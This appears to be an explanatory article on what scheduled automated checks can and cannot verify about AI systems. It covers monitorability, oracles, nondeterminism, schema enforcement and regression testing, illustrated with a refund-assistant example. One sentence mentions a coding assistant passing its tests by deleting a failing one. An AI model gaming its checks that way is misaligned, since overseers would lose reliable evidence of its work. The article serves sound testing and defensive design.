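# What automated recurring checks can and cannot verify about AI system behaviour

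## What a recurring check is and what it means to verify behaviour

Companies that run AI systems test them with recurring checks, which are automated tests that run on a schedule or at every change and use a rule to classify the result as pass, fail or alert. For example, a monitoring program may send a request to the live system every minute to see whether it answers, and a larger batch of stored cases may run each time an engineer edits the system's instructions. Many of these systems run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

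A pass supports a claim about the system, which can be as modest as "the server answered" or as strong as "this system never reveals a customer's address". The dashboard shows the same green light for both. Verifying a behaviour means establishing that the claim about it is true. How far a pass does this depends partly on how engineers built the check and partly on the logic of the claim, because there are some claims that no finite amount of testing can establish.

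### The four parts of a check

An online shop might use an AI assistant to handle refund requests. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the assistant reads the message, the order record and the shop's refund policy, then returns a record in JSON, a standard text format for data. The record contains a decision (approve, refuse or pass to a person), an amount, and a reason that the customer will read. The payment system acts on the decision and the amount without human review.

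A check on this assistant needs an input, such as the kettle message with an order for $40 placed twelve days ago. It also needs an oracle, which determines whether an output is right and could be a stored answer, "approve, 40". A decision rule turns the oracle's verdicts into an outcome, such as "alert if more than two of the 200 stored cases fail", and a schedule sets when the check runs, such as every night at two. Each part limits what a pass means. A nightly run leaves the other hours unexamined, and a check that allows two failures will still pass if the same two cases fail every night.

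Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a working check with all four parts in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Their Stability Monitor checks endpoints, the network addresses at which providers serve models. Its input is a fixed set of prompts, sent in rounds of 800 short requests. Its oracle compares the spread of answers with an earlier baseline, and its rule reports a change once the accumulated statistical evidence crosses a preset threshold. A new round typically starts every few hours. They built the monitor because an endpoint's uptime and speed can look normal while a change of model weights, software or hardware alters its answers. The monitor does not test whether the answers are right, so it reports stability if they were wrong at the start and stay wrong in the same way.

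### Six claims, from weak to strong

The claims that people rest on recurring checks run roughly in this order:

| Claim | For the refund assistant | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The system is up | A request gets an answer within five seconds | It refuses every refund |
| Its output is well formed | Valid JSON with a permitted decision, a number and a text | It approves $4,000 for a $40 kettle |
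| It has not changed | Answers to fixed prompts resemble last month's | Last month's answers were bad |
| It matches known answers | Decision and amount agree with 200 stored cases | It mishandles a request unlike any of the 200 |
| Its answers are acceptable | On sampled live requests, the decision follows policy and the reason is true | The grader erred, or the sample missed the bad ones |
| It never does a given harmful thing | No request, at any time, makes it refund more than the customer paid | The next request may be the one that does |

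The order reflects how much a tester must know or assume to judge each claim. A system can satisfy a later claim without satisfying the earlier ones. For example, a switched-off assistant satisfies the claim that it never overpays anyone, even though it would fail a check that it responds to requests.

Much of the practical work is turning a vague wish into one of these claims. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) does this for a support chatbot that should be "helpful" and "accurate". "Helpful" becomes a reply within five seconds, with next steps the customer can act on and no jargon. "Accurate" becomes factual claims that the retrieved documents support, dates and numbers that match the source, and a refusal to answer when the sources fall short. Software alone can measure response time, JSON validity and the presence of a citation, but helpfulness and clarity need a person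 or a grading model. The simple automatic test for a citation does not verify that the documents support the claims, because an answer can cite a document that contradicts it.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Computer scientists have precise terms for the strongest claims about a program's behaviour. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what must be proved about programs whose parts run at the same time into safety properties, which state that "something will not happen", and liveness properties, which state that "something must happen". Lamport took the names from Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) recounts that he rigorously defined safety in 1984 and that a rigorous definition of liveness followed in 1985.

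That definition of liveness is the work of Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions, namely the permitted ones. Write σ for an execution and σᵢ for its first *i* states. Then:

- *P* is a safety property if, for every σ outside *P*, there is some *i* such that σᵢ followed by any continuation whatever is still outside *P*.
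- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that puts the whole inside *P*.

A safety property is violated at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. For example, an assistant breaks the rule "The assistant never refunds more than the customer paid" once it refunds $400 on a $40 order. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite record of events. If a request has gone a month without a decision, "Every request eventually gets a decision" could still hold, since the decision might come tomorrow.

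Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "every request gets a correct decision" combines the safety property "no request gets an incorrect decision" with the liveness property "every request gets some decision". The switched-off assistant satisfies only the first, so a list of prohibitions alone is a poor specification.

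Engineers use "liveness check" to mean a check that a system is running and answers in time. By the formal definitions, however, "answers every request within five seconds" is a safety property, because once five seconds pass without an answer, no later answer can undo the violation. Similarly, a "safety requirement" for an AI system is anything it must do or never do to avoid harm, which formally can be either a safety or a liveness property. For example, "a customer who mentions suicide must reach a human" is formally a liveness property if it has no deadline. Adding a two-minute deadline makes it a safety property, and a monitor can then detect a breach.

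### What a finite record can settle

The field of runtime verification studies what an observer can conclude by watching a system run. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. If the rule is that an assistant never overpays, a single overpayment makes the verdict false. Until then, the verdict stays inconclusive for as long as the assistant can still make payments. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, explains that a monitor can report a bad state as soon as the system enters it, but would need an infinitely long observation to confirm that the system never will. Dashboards seldom have a separate colour for inconclusive verdicts and show them as green.

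No finite record can refute or confirm "every request is eventually answered". Specialists call a property monitorable if, from any point in any record, some further finite stretch of events could still settle it. "Never overpays" is monitorable because a single overpayment would refute it. So is "at some point approves a refund", because a single approval would confirm it. "Sooner or later the assistant stops inventing policy clauses for good" is not monitorable. Another invented clause does not refute it, since that one might be the last, and a month without one does not confirm it, since the assistant might invent another later.

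*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) proves that a perfect monitor exists only for requirements that permit everything or nothing. A perfect monitor makes no mistakes, catches every violation and confirms every success. The paper assumes that a monitor must reach each verdict from a finite record and can never withdraw it, and that a run may stop at any point, even before the system has done anything. The empty record must therefore either meet the requirement or fail it, and a perfect monitor must give that verdict immediately. If the empty record meets the requirement, the verdict can stay correct only if the requirement holds whatever the system does next. If the empty record fails, the verdict can stay correct only if nothing the system does next could meet the requirement. For all other requirements, engineers must choose which guarantee to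 give up. The paper therefore describes monitorability as a spectrum, in which more properties can be monitored as fewer guarantees are demanded of the monitor.

All this assumes that the observer can see the bad event when it happens, which is often not the case. The shop's log records the customer's message and the assistant's decision, but not the actual condition of the kettle. If a rightful refusal and a wrongful one leave identical logs, no program that reads only the logs can tell them apart, however long it runs. Bollig analyses an abstract version of this case and a milder one in which every hidden fault eventually becomes detectable, but with no upper limit on the delay. Wrongful refusals may well fit the milder case when they come to light only because a customer complains.

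A long record without failures is still useful. It puts a statistical upper limit on how often a failure plausibly occurs, but it doesn't show that failures never occur.

### Requirements that span several records

Suppose two customers report the same fault in the same model of kettle, bought on the same day, and only their names differ. The shop wants them to get the same decision. One customer's record shows a refusal with a defensible reason. Nothing in that record is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the other customer got a refund, so it can't confirm that both got the same decision.

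*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named requirements of this kind and developed a theory of them. A hyperproperty is true or false of a whole set of executions, whereas an ordinary property is true or false of a single execution. One example, from computer security, is noninterference, the rule that the commands of users with high clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Another, from service contracts, is a limit on mean response time over all executions, which a system can meet even if some responses are very slow. Equal treatment is also a hyperproperty. If *T* is the set of all the assistant's executions, equal treatment requires that, for all *t* and *t′* in *T*, if the facts of the case are the same in *t* and *t′*, the decisions are the same.

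*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) explains that monitoring a hyperproperty requires observing a finite set of records instead of just one. A system that grades conversations one by one, however well, therefore cannot check this kind of property. The shop's live traffic rarely includes two customers whose cases differ only in the name, so a tester copies a request, changes the name and submits both.

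### The oracle problem

Telling right outputs from wrong ones is harder than generating test inputs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorts them by the source of the oracle, the means of telling right outputs from wrong ones. In 317 of them the oracle is a formal specification. Another 245 derive it from some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program. In 76 the oracle is implicit, such as the knowledge that a crash is a fault in almost any program. The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle.

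The refund assistant needs all of these kinds of oracle. "The amount must not exceed the price" is a specification, last month's answers are a derived oracle, and a timeout is an implicit one. The shop has no such oracle for checking whether the stated reason is true and fair to this customer. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information in such cases, because people know the unwritten expectations and norms. Grading by another language model is an attempt to automate that judgement.

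An oracle can err in two ways. It misses a failure when it passes a wrong output, and it raises a false alarm when it flags an acceptable one. The standard for judging outputs is what Barr and colleagues call the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody has except in trivial cases. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, so that it misses no failures, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, so that it raises no false alarms. In general, an oracle cannot be both. The test "amount no higher than price" never flags a correct refund, but it passes every wrongful refusal. A word-for-word comparison with a stored correct reply can raise false alarms, such as rejecting "the item was damaged on arrival" because the stored text says "the kettle arrived broken".

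### Identical requests, different answers

Word-for-word comparison is also difficult with language models because the same request can produce different text each time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) separates intended variation from unintended. Intended variation comes from sampling. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the software draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. As *T* approaches zero, the highest-scoring token is always chosen, so the output at temperature zero should be fixed. In practice, the scores themselves shift slightly between identical requests, which is the unintended variation.

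*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, traces the cause to how servers batch requests. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and a different size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round when they add, the order can affect the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A different order can therefore change the last digits of the scores the model gives to tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues from a different word.

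The company asked one large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With rewritten routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Leshin and colleagues point out that a customer who rents a model through a provider has no control over the provider's load.

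Queens is in New York City, so that variation is harmless, but variation between runs can also affect accuracy. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test suite changed by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined the probabilities behind the text and found the variation negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If that carries over to the shop, a plainly broken kettle gets the same decision every time. The decision varies in the borderline cases a tester most wants to know about, where "approve" and "refuse" have similar probabilities.

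The shop does not need identical text. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters if it affects properties the surrounding process depends on. For refunds, those are the decision, the amount and whether the stated reason is true, but not how the reason is worded.

The decision rule has to tolerate any variation that the oracle doesn't filter out. Suppose a nightly suite compares 100 replies word for word, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being harmlessly reworded. If these changes are independent, at least one reply differs on 87 per cent of nights, and the staff soon stop reading the alerts. Raising the threshold to more than five mismatches cuts the false alarms to about one night in 65, but then a new fault that affects only the kettle case will usually go undetected. Comparing only the decision and the amount prevents false alarms caused by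 wording. Borderline cases also need repeated runs, as does the test of two customers with different names. One approval and one refusal may be chance, so the tester has to submit each version many times and compare the approval rates.

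## Checks that the system is running and its output has the right form

Software can verify the two weakest claims about the refund assistant, that it is running and that its output has the right form, without interpreting its answers. Software can also verify some stronger claims this way, if engineers can reduce them to a comparison between records.

### Heartbeats and test requests

A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at fixed intervals, for example every ten seconds. A monitor raises an alert when several in a row fail to arrive. A heartbeat proves that the program was running a moment ago and could reach the monitor, but not that it can do its job, because the part that sends the signal may keep working while the part that handles refund requests is stuck.

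A scheduled test request comes closer to what a customer experiences. A monitoring program outside the system sends a request and waits for the reply. If the reply arrives in time with status code 200, the web's standard code for success, everything the request passed through worked on that occasion. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, considers one or two such requests a minute enough for a service that is allowed nine hours of downtime a year. The check misses any outage that begins and ends between two requests.

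A test request verifies more when it uses more parts of the system. A request for the start page of a shop's AI assistant can succeed while the model behind it is down. The shop learns more by sending a message about a broken kettle on a dummy order, because the reply requires a model call, a database lookup and a decision. But an HTTP 200 code shows only that the server completed the exchange. Google counts a 200 reply with the wrong content as an error, and notes that only an end-to-end test can detect it. Such a test needs something to compare the content against, such as a stored expected answer. The test request can also keep succeeding after the provider has replaced the model.

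### Latency and error-rate alerts

Latency and error-rate alerts use real traffic. The monitor records how long each reply took and whether the server reported an error, and applies a rule such as "alert if more than 1 per cent of requests in five minutes fail or take longer than five seconds". A pass shows that nearly all requests in those five minutes got some reply in time.

An alert on mean response time could easily miss a small share of very slow requests. Google gives the example of a service with a mean of 100 milliseconds in which 1 per cent of requests take five seconds. Failures can also make a service look faster, because an error often comes back sooner than a real answer. If the refund assistant starts refusing every customer in one brief sentence, its latency improves, because a language model needs less time to write a shorter reply, and its error rate stays at zero.

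Engineers sometimes loosen a rule because it produces too many alerts, and a pass then proves less. The team running Bigtable, a Google storage system, once did this temporarily by basing its target on the 75th percentile of response times. A service can meet that target no matter how slow the slowest quarter of its requests are.

### Schema validation

A schema is a machine-readable description of the structure an output must have. The refund assistant's schema might require exactly three fields: a decision ("approve", "refuse" or "pass to person"), an amount from 0 to 500, and a reason in text. A validator parses the output as JSON, then confirms that it has these three fields and no others, and that each value has the right type and is within the permitted range. Code can do this for every output before the payment system acts, and it determines exactly whether the output matches the schema.

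Suppose the assistant answers the kettle message with "approve", 400 and "Your kettle arrived broken, so we have refunded the full price." The order was for $40. The types are right and 400 is below the schema's maximum of 500, so the object is valid, but it refunds the customer $360 too much. Lowering the maximum would not solve the problem, because the right limit differs from order to order and the validator has no access to the order. Google's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for the feature that makes its Gemini models follow a schema, warns that valid JSON can hold wrong values and tells developers to validate the values in their own code.

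In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and compared their JSON output with a reference answer written by people and cross-checked by a second model. The benchmark has 5,000 records from Wikipedia passages, 209 from document images and 115 from recorded meetings. All models received the images and recordings as text, so the scores reflect how well they extract information, not how well they process images or audio. An output is valid if it parses and satisfies the schema. Value accuracy is the share of individual values that exactly match the reference, and an invalid output scores zero.

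The models with the best value accuracy for each kind of source had these results:

| Source | Model | Valid JSON | Values exactly right | Values with partial credit | Whole answers exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% | 52.6% |
| Images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% | 11.3% |
| Audio | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% | 0.9% at most |

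On text, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of valid JSON, at 99.97 per cent, but it got every value right in only 48.6 per cent of its answers. On audio, two models produced valid JSON 99.1 per cent of the time but got fewer than a fifth of the values right.

Exact matching makes these results look worse than they are. A model that writes "United States" where the reference has "American" scores zero for that value, and so does one that lists the right items in a different order. The partial-credit column, which rewards overlapping words, is fairer to such answers. Other mismatches are real errors, such as a target market of "25 to 35" when the people in the meeting had agreed on 15 to 35. Stronger models have come out since, and the benchmark was run with step-by-step reasoning turned off where possible, so current systems may well get more values right. A validator would still pass the wrong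 ones, because it doesn't compare the output with the source.

### Forcing the model to produce valid structure

Constrained decoding prevents invalid structure instead of detecting it afterwards. Before the model chooses each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

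OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for its version of this feature, says that responses will follow the developer's schema unless the model refuses a request for safety reasons or the response reaches its length limit before the JSON is complete. The software may also enforce only part of the schema. Google's version ignores the parts it does not support, while OpenAI's returns an error. *DConstrain* (2026) examined 305 schemas that its own tool had rejected. For 124 of them, it found JSON that broke the schema but that XGrammar, another constrained-decoding engine, accepted. The sample contained only rejected schemas, so this is not a general error rate. When Singh and colleagues asked providers to enforce the schema on the audio records, the share of valid JSON rose for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9 to 80.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. It is therefore still worth running a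 separate validator on the finished output.

Forcing the structure can also hide a failure. Suppose a customer writes only "kettle, refund please", and the right response is to ask for a photo, but the schema doesn't include that option. Without constraints, the model would put "ask for a photo" in the decision field with probability 0.70, "approve" with 0.20, "refuse" with 0.08 and "pass to person" with 0.02. The output would fail validation 70 per cent of the time, and the shop's software could then send the request to an employee. With constrained decoding, the allowed options have a total probability *Z* of 0.30, so the probability of "approve" rises to 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. Every output then passes the format check, but about two thirds of them approve a refund that the assistant had no basis for deciding.

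A missing option is easy to overlook because OpenAI requires every field in a schema to be mandatory. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. In the OpenAI forum thread *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reported getting a filled-in invoice from empty input, though the same test through the API did not reproduce it. The remedy is to give the model a valid way to decline, such as an empty value or a fourth decision, "more information needed". The shop can then count how often the assistant declines.

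### Visible failures and valid wrong answers

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured this shift on three small models, each with fewer than 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered 1,000 simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 12.0 per cent of outputs were valid and right, 49.5 per cent were valid and wrong, and 38.5 per cent were invalid. With an enforced schema, 11.0 per cent were valid and right, 88.9 per cent were valid and wrong, and almost none were invalid. The share of usable answers hardly changed, but nearly all the failures that a parser would have caught were replaced by ones it could not catch. Enforcement also lowered accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent, if we include right answers inside broken JSON.

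Larger models show a similar pattern. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, had 22 open models with up to 70 billion parameters extract data from 995 messages, such as support tickets and equipment loans, and compared five ways of requesting JSON. The two best both put the schema and an example in the prompt, and one of them also enforced the schema:

| Total over all models | Prompt only | Prompt and enforced schema |
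|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Outputs right in every detail | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Part of the rise in wrong values comes from how they are counted, since an output that fails completely adds none to the total. This counting effect cannot explain why the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 433 perfect outputs to 364. Enforcing the schema without describing it in the prompt gave worse results, with 28,903 wrong values and 6,129 perfect outputs.

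Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding itself makes answers worse. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that it cannot lower the probability of the right answer if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the schema permits that answer. This is because the constrained probability is the original probability divided by the product of the *Z* values at each step, and each *Z* is at most 1. In the photo example, the probability of "approve" rises from 0.20 to 0.67, which is an improvement if approval is right. The proof does not apply if the right answer is to ask for a photo, because the schema excludes it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues also ran experiments on eleven open models, and they attribute most of the reported losses to differences in prompts and output formats.

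This proof bears on Ray's most striking result, which came from a separate test in which a model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with or without schema enforcement, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent when the schema was enforced. In one case the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes. If the unconstrained entries were already valid, masking invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. The drop more likely came from some other difference between the two set-ups, such as the wording of the prompt or a spacing or field order that the software imposed.

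The size of the effect matters more to the shop than its cause, and it varies widely. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that enforcement raised one small model's content accuracy from 77 to 99 per cent on 14 tasks. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) also reports gains for weaker models, but a fall from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent for a model with 405 billion parameters. The shop therefore has to compare its own assistant's accuracy with and without enforcement. The rate of valid JSON does not show whether accuracy rose or fell, because enforcement pushes that rate towards 100 per cent in both cases.

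### Rules that code can decide exactly

Some requirements go beyond structure and still need no judgement, because code can decide them by comparing the output with trusted records. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, gives the example of an output whose item count is 47 although its list has one entry. Each field is valid alone, and a few lines of code expose the contradiction. Other rules of this kind are common in systems that take actions:

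| Rule | What the code compares | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Only permitted tools | The requested tool with a fixed list | The assistant uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose |
| Spending limit | The refund, plus earlier refunds on the order, with the amount paid | The customer was owed less, or nothing |
| Required approval | The action with a recorded approval for that order and amount | The employee approved it without reading it |
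| Totals add up | The sum of the items with the stated total | The items themselves are wrong |
| Cited records exist | Each cited order or policy clause with the database | The clause exists but does not support the decision |
| Code passes its tests | The program's results with the expected ones | The program fails on inputs that no test covers |

These verdicts are reliable only if the records behind them are. If the assistant itself fills in a field called "amount paid", comparing the refund with that field shows only that the assistant was consistent, so the code has to read the amount from the order database instead. Likewise, a coding assistant that can edit its own tests can make them pass by deleting the one that fails.

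tianpan.co's *Structured Output Is Not Structured Thinking* (2026) recommends starting with the comparisons that need the fewest resources, such as date ranges, then running database lookups, and using a grading model only for questions that rules cannot settle.

### Limits enforced outside the model

The shop could write "never refund more than the customer paid" in the assistant's instructions. That makes an overpayment less likely, but a confusing or manipulative message might still cause one. Alternatively, the shop can enforce the limit in the payment service, which treats the model's output as a request. When the assistant returns "approve, 400", the service looks up the order, finds that the customer paid $40 and has had no refund, and rejects the payment. The limit holds whatever the model writes, because the service only compares the requested amount with the amount still refundable.

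This also gives the shop a better reason to believe the strongest kind of claim. No finite record of tests can confirm that the assistant will never overpay. An engineer who reads the comparison in the payment service, however, can reason about every possible amount at once. The conclusion depends on some conditions:

- Every refund goes through the service, and the assistant has no other way to give customers money, such as gift cards.
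- The assistant cannot change the limit or the order record.
- Two refunds that arrive at the same moment cannot both go through because each was checked before the other was recorded.

Recurring checks can test some of these conditions. Every night, a program could request a $41 refund on a $40 dummy order and raise an alert if the service accepts it. Tests that send only legitimate requests would not detect a missing refund limit. Google gives a similar example, in which a software update drops the access rules and lets everyone read private content. Every request then succeeds, so the error rate looks very good despite the fault.

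An external limit can block an action but cannot make the assistant take the right one. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the payment service receives no request to reject. A timer can pass a request to an employee if the assistant hasn't decided within two minutes, but a wrong decision made in that time also stops the timer.

The assistant can also cause harm while staying within the limits. Suppose only the kettle's lid arrived cracked, and the shop's policy is to refund $8 for a new lid. The assistant refunds $40, which is no more than the customer paid, so the payment goes through. Now suppose the crack is in the base, and the assistant refuses the refund and tells the customer that the kettle is safe to use. No spending rule applies because no money moves. A person or a grading model has to read the text to find the danger.

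Finally, code enforces a rule even when the rule is badly written. If the shop requires approval for any single refund above $100, the assistant can pay out $270 on a large order in three refunds of $90 without approval. Chavan found a simpler gap in a task that required a model to search the web and then send an email. The schema required only "at least one" action, so the smallest model passed after searching the web without sending an email. Requiring both actions would have closed that gap, but it would not have caught another model that performed both and sent an email whose entire body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

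## Regression test suites

The shop needs a regression suite to test whether the refund assistant matches known answers. A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that engineers rerun after each change to find behaviour that has got worse. The shop's suite of 200 stored cases runs every night and whenever someone edits the assistant's instructions, switches to another model or rewrites the refund policy.

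### Choosing the cases

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) recommends drawing the cases from core workflows, past failures, and rules on policy, privacy and bias. The shop's core tasks include handling reports of broken kettles, late parcels and wrong items. Its past failures come from complaints. When an employee finds a wrongly refused refund, the request goes into the suite with the correct decision. Policy cases cover requests where a mistake would do the most harm, such as a message asking for another customer's address, or a report of an electric shock, which a person must see. Zhou freezes the suite so that changes to the questions cannot affect the score.

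Test cases based on past failures help catch old faults that return. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without good tests often find problems only in production, where fixing one failure creates others. Commey suggests a suite of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run on every change.

Live traffic is a good source of cases, but turning it into tests takes work. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how their company, Tursio, drew 110 test questions from hundreds of production workloads. Tursio's product turns questions about business data into database queries. The easy questions need only basic operations such as filtering and sorting. The moderate ones include queries that had failed before and rewordings of easy questions, and the hard ones leave part of the query implicit. Employees still had to inspect the questions by hand,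 and they could not find enough that required combining several tables.

### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that blocks a change until the suite's results meet stated conditions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies write down what the system must do, group the tests by risk, and set conditions for each group. In the paper's example, an assistant that writes server code must pass more than 95 per cent of its database tests, produce valid JSON every time and commit no security violations. If a new model fails any condition, the gate blocks it and triggers a review.

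The shop could similarly accept a few failures in ordinary refund cases, since some are borderline, but none in cases that test whether the assistant reveals an address. If the whole suite had a single threshold of 95 per cent, a model could reveal addresses in ten of the 200 cases and still pass.

A company can use a regression suite to reject a worse model only while the old one is still available. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, the model Tursio had built its product on, and three months' notice for its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4-32k had passed every test in Tursio's suite, but GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 passed 98 per cent. Among other faults, the newer models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. Tursio could not stay on the old model, so its engineers rewrote the prompts until GPT-4.1 passed every test.

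Providers can also change a hosted model without announcing it, and then no release triggers the gate. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider, although variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

### Stored answers and execution

Exact match is a suitable oracle where only one value is right, as with the refund decision and the amount.

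Testers check generated code by running it on known inputs and comparing the results, because two programs can look quite different and both be right. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares an old and a new model this way. Each model writes ten Python programs for every task. The tool runs the programs against tests, scans the code for faults such as missing imports, and measures speed and memory use.

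The shop can also use execution, with a copy of its own systems. It replays the kettle message and looks up the order in the copied database. The case passes if the database shows one refund of $40 and no other change. This catches an assistant that writes "we have refunded you" without issuing the refund.

Both methods need someone to work out the right result in advance. A grading model can judge free text without a stored answer, but it makes errors of its own.

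### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing also works without a stored answer. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. If a customer writes "my kettle turned up smashed" instead of "my kettle arrived broken", the decision and the amount must stay the same, whatever the right decision is. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a necessary condition for correctness. A violation reveals a fault even if nobody knows which of the two outputs is wrong.

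The shop could use these relations:

| Change to the request | Required result |
|---|---|
| Reword the complaint | Same decision and amount |
| Change the customer's name | Same decision and amount |
| Raise the price paid from $40 to $60 | A full refund rises to $60 |
| Move the purchase date to before the returns period | An approval becomes a refusal |
| Change "arrived broken" to "did not arrive broken" | An approval becomes a refusal |

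In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) points out that once a tester has written a relation, software can apply it to potentially millions of inputs. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), his group collected 191 relations for language tasks from 1,024 papers, including paraphrases that must leave the output unchanged and negations that must change it. The group implemented 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed, and for some relations up to 80 per cent failed.

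The researchers examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62 per cent were genuine faults. The rest were false alarms, which can arise when a rewording changes the meaning or when two different outputs are both acceptable. For example, changing "the kettle arrived broken" to "the kettle broke" leaves open whether the customer dropped it. Because some false alarms are unavoidable, Terragni suggests rerunning the tests after each change and watching for a rise in the failure rate.

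Metamorphic tests can also miss consistent errors. An assistant that refuses every refund satisfies all five relations in the table, because it never approves anything and never changes its decision. The shop still needs stored cases where the right decision is to approve the refund.

### Right before, wrong now

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, which researchers call negative flips. An average can hide them completely. Suppose the shop tests a new model on its 200 cases and gets these results:

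| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 146 | 14 |
| Old model wrong | 14 | 26 |

Both models get 160 of 200 cases right, so the score stays at 80 per cent. But the new model mishandles 14 requests that the old one handled correctly, and fixes 14 others. If the new failures are all reports of electrical faults and the fixed cases are all about late parcels, the new model is more dangerous at the same score.

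Negative flips occur even when an update clearly improves a model overall. Sheng and Lu examined five updates within families of small open models, and each update raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On the HumanEval programming tasks, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 tasks, depending on the update, and the new models failed between 10 and 17 of those. Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that would predict which cases would break, such as low confidence in the new model or a large shift in its probabilities. No single sign worked for all tasks and updates, so finding the broken cases requires rerunning them.

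Some flips are only noise. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon ran the same model twice with identical settings on 25,282 questions, and 1.3 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong. They also tested a compressed version that stores numbers in 8 bits. Its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.04 percentage points, but 8.7 per cent of the answers (about 2,200) had switched. Kübler and colleagues see no evidence of degradation because the gains and losses balanced, which is a reasonable way to judge a model's general ability. The shop also needs to know which answers switched, because getting one more late-parcel refund right does not make up for missing a report of an electric shock.

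### Scores for groups of cases

When a single test case changes from pass to fail, the cause may be chance, while a score for the whole suite does not show what got worse. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers of coding agents who see an overall benchmark score change by a few percentage points and have no idea why. Scoring related cases together is a compromise between checking each case separately and relying on one overall score.

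Commey's experiments show how much an overall score can conceal. He added generic rules to the prompts of a small model, Qwen 2.5, and ran three sets of 30 cases:

| Cases passed | Original prompt | With generic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data as JSON | 4 | 22 |
| Answering from documents, with citations | 26 | 9 |
| Following format and refusal instructions | 20 | 17 |
| Total of 90 | 50 | 48 |

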